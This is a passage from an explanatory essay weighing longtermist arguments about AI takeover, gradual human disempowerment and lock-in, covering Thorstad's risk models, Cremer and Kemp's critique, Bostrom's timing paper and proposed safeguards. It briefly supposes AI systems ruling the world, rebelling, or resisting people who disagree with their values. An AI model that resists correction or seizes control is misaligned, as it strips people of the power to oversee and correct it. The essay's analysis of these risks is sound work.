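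Permanence deserves more than a negligible probability because there are mechanisms that could make an arrangement last, and MacAskill adds that powerful people will probably want to use them. His Forethought essay lists purges by popes, monarchs and dictators. The crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. This is good evidence that rulers try to eliminate rival beliefs and sometimes succeed. It is much harder to say whether the crusade still affects how good the world is today, which is the critics' point. MacAskill and Assadi think a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

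### If the danger returns every century

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts most of the longtermists' moral assumptions but objects to their calculations. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he shows that a higher risk is not always more important to reduce.

His starting point is a model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human existence is worth v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity survives i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i, so the future is worth

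V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth only four centuries at a risk of 20 per cent per century, but 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving secures this century and the chance of all the later ones, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The work is therefore worth

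fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out because, when the risk is high, the same proportional cut reduces it by more percentage points, but the future it saves is shorter. Halving a 20 per cent risk is therefore worth as much as halving a 2 per cent risk, and removing this century's risk is worth one century. That would still be a huge achievement, but it is worth far less than the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's calculation.

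Thorstad's models cover only extinction, but the reasoning extends to permanent disempowerment. Suppose the risk of falling under machine rule is r in every century, a century under machine rule is worth a fraction q of a free century's value v, and machine rule lasts until the end of a very long but finite future. Avoiding it this century gains 1/r more free centuries on average, each better by (1 − q)v, so cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth about f(1 − q)v. If q is 25 per cent, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 7.5 per cent of one free century. Although the loss would be permanent, avoiding it now only postpones it if the same danger returns every century.

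Thorstad tests several ways of avoiding this result. If population growth or better lives make each century worth more than the last, prevention becomes more valuable. But with a 20 per cent risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only half a century if value grows linearly, and 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of time. Cutting the risk in *every* future century by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by 90 per cent is worth 45 centuries.

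The "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the present danger is temporary and people who survive it will be very safe from then on, does restore very large values. The table shows Thorstad's results for a one-tenth cut in this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20 per cent per century until the perilous period ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
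|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The case for putting this risk first requires the danger to be brief and followed by great safety. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 per cent chance of death each day for a weekend with someone who faces it each day for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

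He doubts the usual reasons for expecting safety to follow. He finds no account of how humanity would grow wise enough to cut risk many times over. The argument that richer societies may spend more on safety rests on a model that he thinks wrongly treats consumption as the main source of danger, when most of the feared risks come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but natural risks are a tiny part of the total on Ord's estimates, and a few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a hostile superintelligence that controlled Earth.

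AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every risk. Thorstad leaves this route aside because it raises too many questions for a single paper, but it is the one most relevant to permanent loss of control. Keeping the risk at 0.01 per cent per century for thousands of centuries requires some institution, balance of power or feature of technology to keep working for all that time. Lasting safety is therefore itself a kind of lock-in. If nothing can be that stable, a dictatorship or machine government will not last either, and the loss of control is not permanent. If such stability is possible, both permanent loss of control and permanent protection against it are possible.

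An awkward possibility between these is that only a tightly centralised regime could stay stable, while a free society would keep facing new dangers. Humanity could then lose control permanently but could never rule out losing it, so prevention work would have roughly the limited value it has in Thorstad's model. People who want to put this risk first therefore need to argue that a civilisation can be safe and still leave its members in charge.

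In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's claim about cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point. The cut looks tiny only because Bostrom measures it over the whole future. For humanity to have even a millionth of a percentage point chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century has to be below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that many longtermists estimate for this century.

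Thorstad also argues that preventing one catastrophe does less good if another is likely to follow. In one published estimate, a $250 billion programme against biological threats would save each year of future life at a cost of $18 to $50. When he assumes a total risk of 20 per cent per century from all causes and keeps the other assumptions, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. The same argument would apply to a programme that prevented AI takeover but left the risks of pandemics and nuclear war unchanged.

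*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that even a constant risk might be far lower than critics assume. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that a common figure of 0.1 per cent a year is at least ten times too high. A tenfold reduction would lower the risk per century from about 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. The paper also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to be nearly certain that humans will, or won't, survive a billion years.

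Beckstead's point has a large effect on the arithmetic. Suppose someone gives only a 1 per cent chance that humanity, if it survives this century, will then be safe for the next ten million centuries. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent is then worth about 2,000 centuries, nearly all of it from that 1 per cent chance. Thorstad's formula is correct under its own assumptions. The dispute is about how likely those assumptions are to be wrong, and whether people should let small chances of enormous value decide what they do.

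### Can anyone change the odds?

A risk can be likely, terrible and permanent and still be a poor target for effort if nobody knows how to reduce it. This objection seems to apply especially to work on disempowerment, because people could lose influence gradually through thousands of separate decisions. Unlike a vaccine programme, which can count infections, this work would have no test for whether it had made the loss less likely.

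MacAskill largely accepts this about his own proposals. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he warns that nobody has vetted them deeply and that many may be misguided or even harmful. Given how early the work is, he often recommends more research as the next step, which is reasonable but hard to prove wrong.

The earlier table shows how hard disempowerment risk can be to reduce, relative to extinction risk, before the case for putting it first fails. If an AI-run future would be worth 25, working on disempowerment is the better choice as long as it removes at least a third as many percentage points of risk as the same effort would remove from extinction risk. If the AI-run future would be worth 90, work on disempowerment has to remove at least two and a half times as many.

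People disagree about what is feasible, including whether AI progress can be slowed. If the United States slowed down, China might race ahead, and each country has a reason to break an agreement before the other does. MacAskill still sees some grounds for hope. An economy that doubled every six months would threaten the people now in charge, so leaders in both countries might prefer a slower pace. Each country would also probably notice if the other cheated, and could respond in kind. These arguments don't establish that the two governments would reach an agreement, but they suggest that it is possible.

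### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to how existential-risk research defines its subject. They argue that the field's dominant approach, which they call "techno-utopian", combines three minority views: that technology should carry people beyond present human nature, that morality requires the greatest total well-being, and that the distant future matters most. Under Bostrom's definition, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably on Earth for a billion years without major new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if a nuclear war had killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it unintuitive to treat the two as equally bad.

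Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. They also point out that most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that much of its money comes from very rich donors. None of this makes the field's ideas false, and Cremer and Kemp say as much about unrepresentative views. But they worry that a small group may shape policy for everyone using assumptions that few people share.

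Cremer and Kemp call one danger "response risk", meaning that measures against a catastrophe may do more harm than good. MacAskill and Assadi's strong world government would be an example, and so would an agency that monitored every large computer to prevent an AI takeover. As remedies, Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, to study catastrophes separately from the question of which futures are good, and to let a much wider public judge the policies.

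Separating the two subjects is easy for extinction, because everyone can agree on what it would be, but harder for disempowerment. Researchers could describe a loss of influence and estimate its probability without judging it, but they can't rank it against pandemics without saying how bad it would be. A global tyranny is a catastrophe on almost any moral view, but a world where people are comfortable and powerless is a catastrophe mainly for those who value self-government highly or think humanity could do far better. Wide consultation would be most useful in the second case. The objection also supports some concern about disempowerment, since anyone who believes ordinary people should decide the future has a reason to worry about a world in which they can't.

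### What about people alive now?

People who give most weight to the present generation's interests may reach a very different conclusion about AI, even if they accept that it is dangerous. Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to establish the case for caution, explores this view in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will eventually die of something, but a superintelligence might cure ageing and disease.

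To see how strong this consideration can be, suppose someone expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence, or 1,000 if it arrives and goes well, but would die at once if it goes badly. Developing superintelligence raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster is below 96 per cent. The 1,000-year figure is invented, but the simplest model in the paper gives a similar threshold of about 97 per cent. Bostrom has said that the model isn't meant to show that such a risk would be acceptable.

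His fuller models allow for progress in safety, people caring less about later years, and each extra year of life adding less value than the one before. Even so, accepting a high probability of catastrophe is often the best choice in these models. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause briefly before using it fully, though he adds that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. In the introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that the paper does not analyse timing from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, and that other important factors would also affect the best timing overall.

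The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and in *Full speed ahead* he reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of it. Bostrom's narrow question partly protects the paper from this criticism, but readers who want to hurry could easily quote the conclusion without the question.

On this view, disempowerment matters more the longer present people can expect to live. If they live for another 40 years, a comfortable world run by machines may do them little harm, and the long-run loss falls on people who don't exist yet. But if superintelligence lets them live for thousands of years, as in Bostrom's argument, they will have to live under whatever arrangement it creates, so even a purely selfish person has more reason to care about who will be in charge and whether anyone can remove them. Present people may also care about more than their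 own lifespan, such as their children or living in a world they can understand.

Thorstad allows that some preventive measures may be cheap enough to be worthwhile for their benefits to people alive today, without counting benefits in the distant future. Reliable controls on military AI are a plausible candidate.

### Where the effort goes

An extra researcher usually achieves more on a problem that few people have worked on, because the easiest useful work is still available. If 1,000 people study one problem and 20 study another, and each doubling of the workforce produces roughly equal progress, one more person adds about 50 times as much to the smaller field. This assumes the problems are otherwise alike, but a field may be small because there is little that anyone can do.

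Of the three parts of this subject, AI takeover has the most established research programme. Work on gradual disempowerment is newer, and official definitions still barely cover it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions passive loss of control in a footnote, and the team at Apollo Research left human disempowerment off its scale. So little had been written about lock-in by 2021 that Karnofsky knew of no in-depth technical report to support his own argument. These examples suggest where attention has gone, but they don't measure how many people work on each part or how much money it receives.

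People who worry about takeover mostly try to make AI systems safe. MacAskill lists three main approaches. *Corrigible* systems let people correct them, *control* measures stop a system from doing harm even if it tries, and *value-aligned* systems aim to do good. Researchers can also design systems that would gain little from ruling the world, or offer them better options, such as payment for their work.

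MacAskill would give value-alignment more weight than it gets now. AI advisers with good character might improve human decisions, and if humans lost control anyway, the systems that replaced them might build something worthwhile. If disempowerment has a 5 per cent chance and would leave a future worth 25 on the earlier table's scale, raising that value to 35 would do as much good as cutting the probability by two-thirds of a percentage point. But a system with strong moral views of its own may resist people who disagree with it. MacAskill also doubts that companies will build systems that question their own morality, because customers and managers want predictable ones.

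The response to gradual disempowerment lies more in economics, law and politics. Kulveit et al. and Sahoo propose taxes, oversight rules and protected budgets, and MacAskill suggests that requiring people to supervise robots could delay a fully automated economy. He would also make excellent AI advisers widely available, so that citizens know how to defend their influence while they still have some. Most of these measures cost money or slow a country down, so they are hard for one country to sustain alone.

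Researchers who focus on lock-in want to delay irreversible decisions or improve how people make them. To make a coup harder, they propose that governments buy military AI from several companies, have more than one branch of government oversee it, and require the systems to refuse unlawful orders. Allies of the United States could also keep some bargaining power by expanding their role in making advanced chips, where Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already have a part.

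Another proposal is to give major new laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. An expiry date protects people only if they still have the power to refuse renewal, so it would work better against premature agreements than against a ruler who already commands the army.

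The ownership of space may be the most neglected of these questions. Nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and MacAskill expects that whoever reaches them first will keep them unless governments agree otherwise. He says the people who could set the rules don't discuss this seriously, presumably because they think rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years is vanishingly unlikely. One modest step would be a clause in new space laws making any claim beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. It would meet little opposition now because few people expect it to matter.

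The three kinds of work sometimes conflict. If one country had a long lead in AI, it could slow down and test its systems without losing its lead, which would reduce the risk of AI takeover. The same lead would make it easier for that country, or a few people within it, to dominate everyone else. Giving AI systems legal rights might reduce their incentive to rebel, and would protect them if they can suffer. But if they could also vote and own property, and soon outnumbered people, humans could lose most of their influence through lawful elections.
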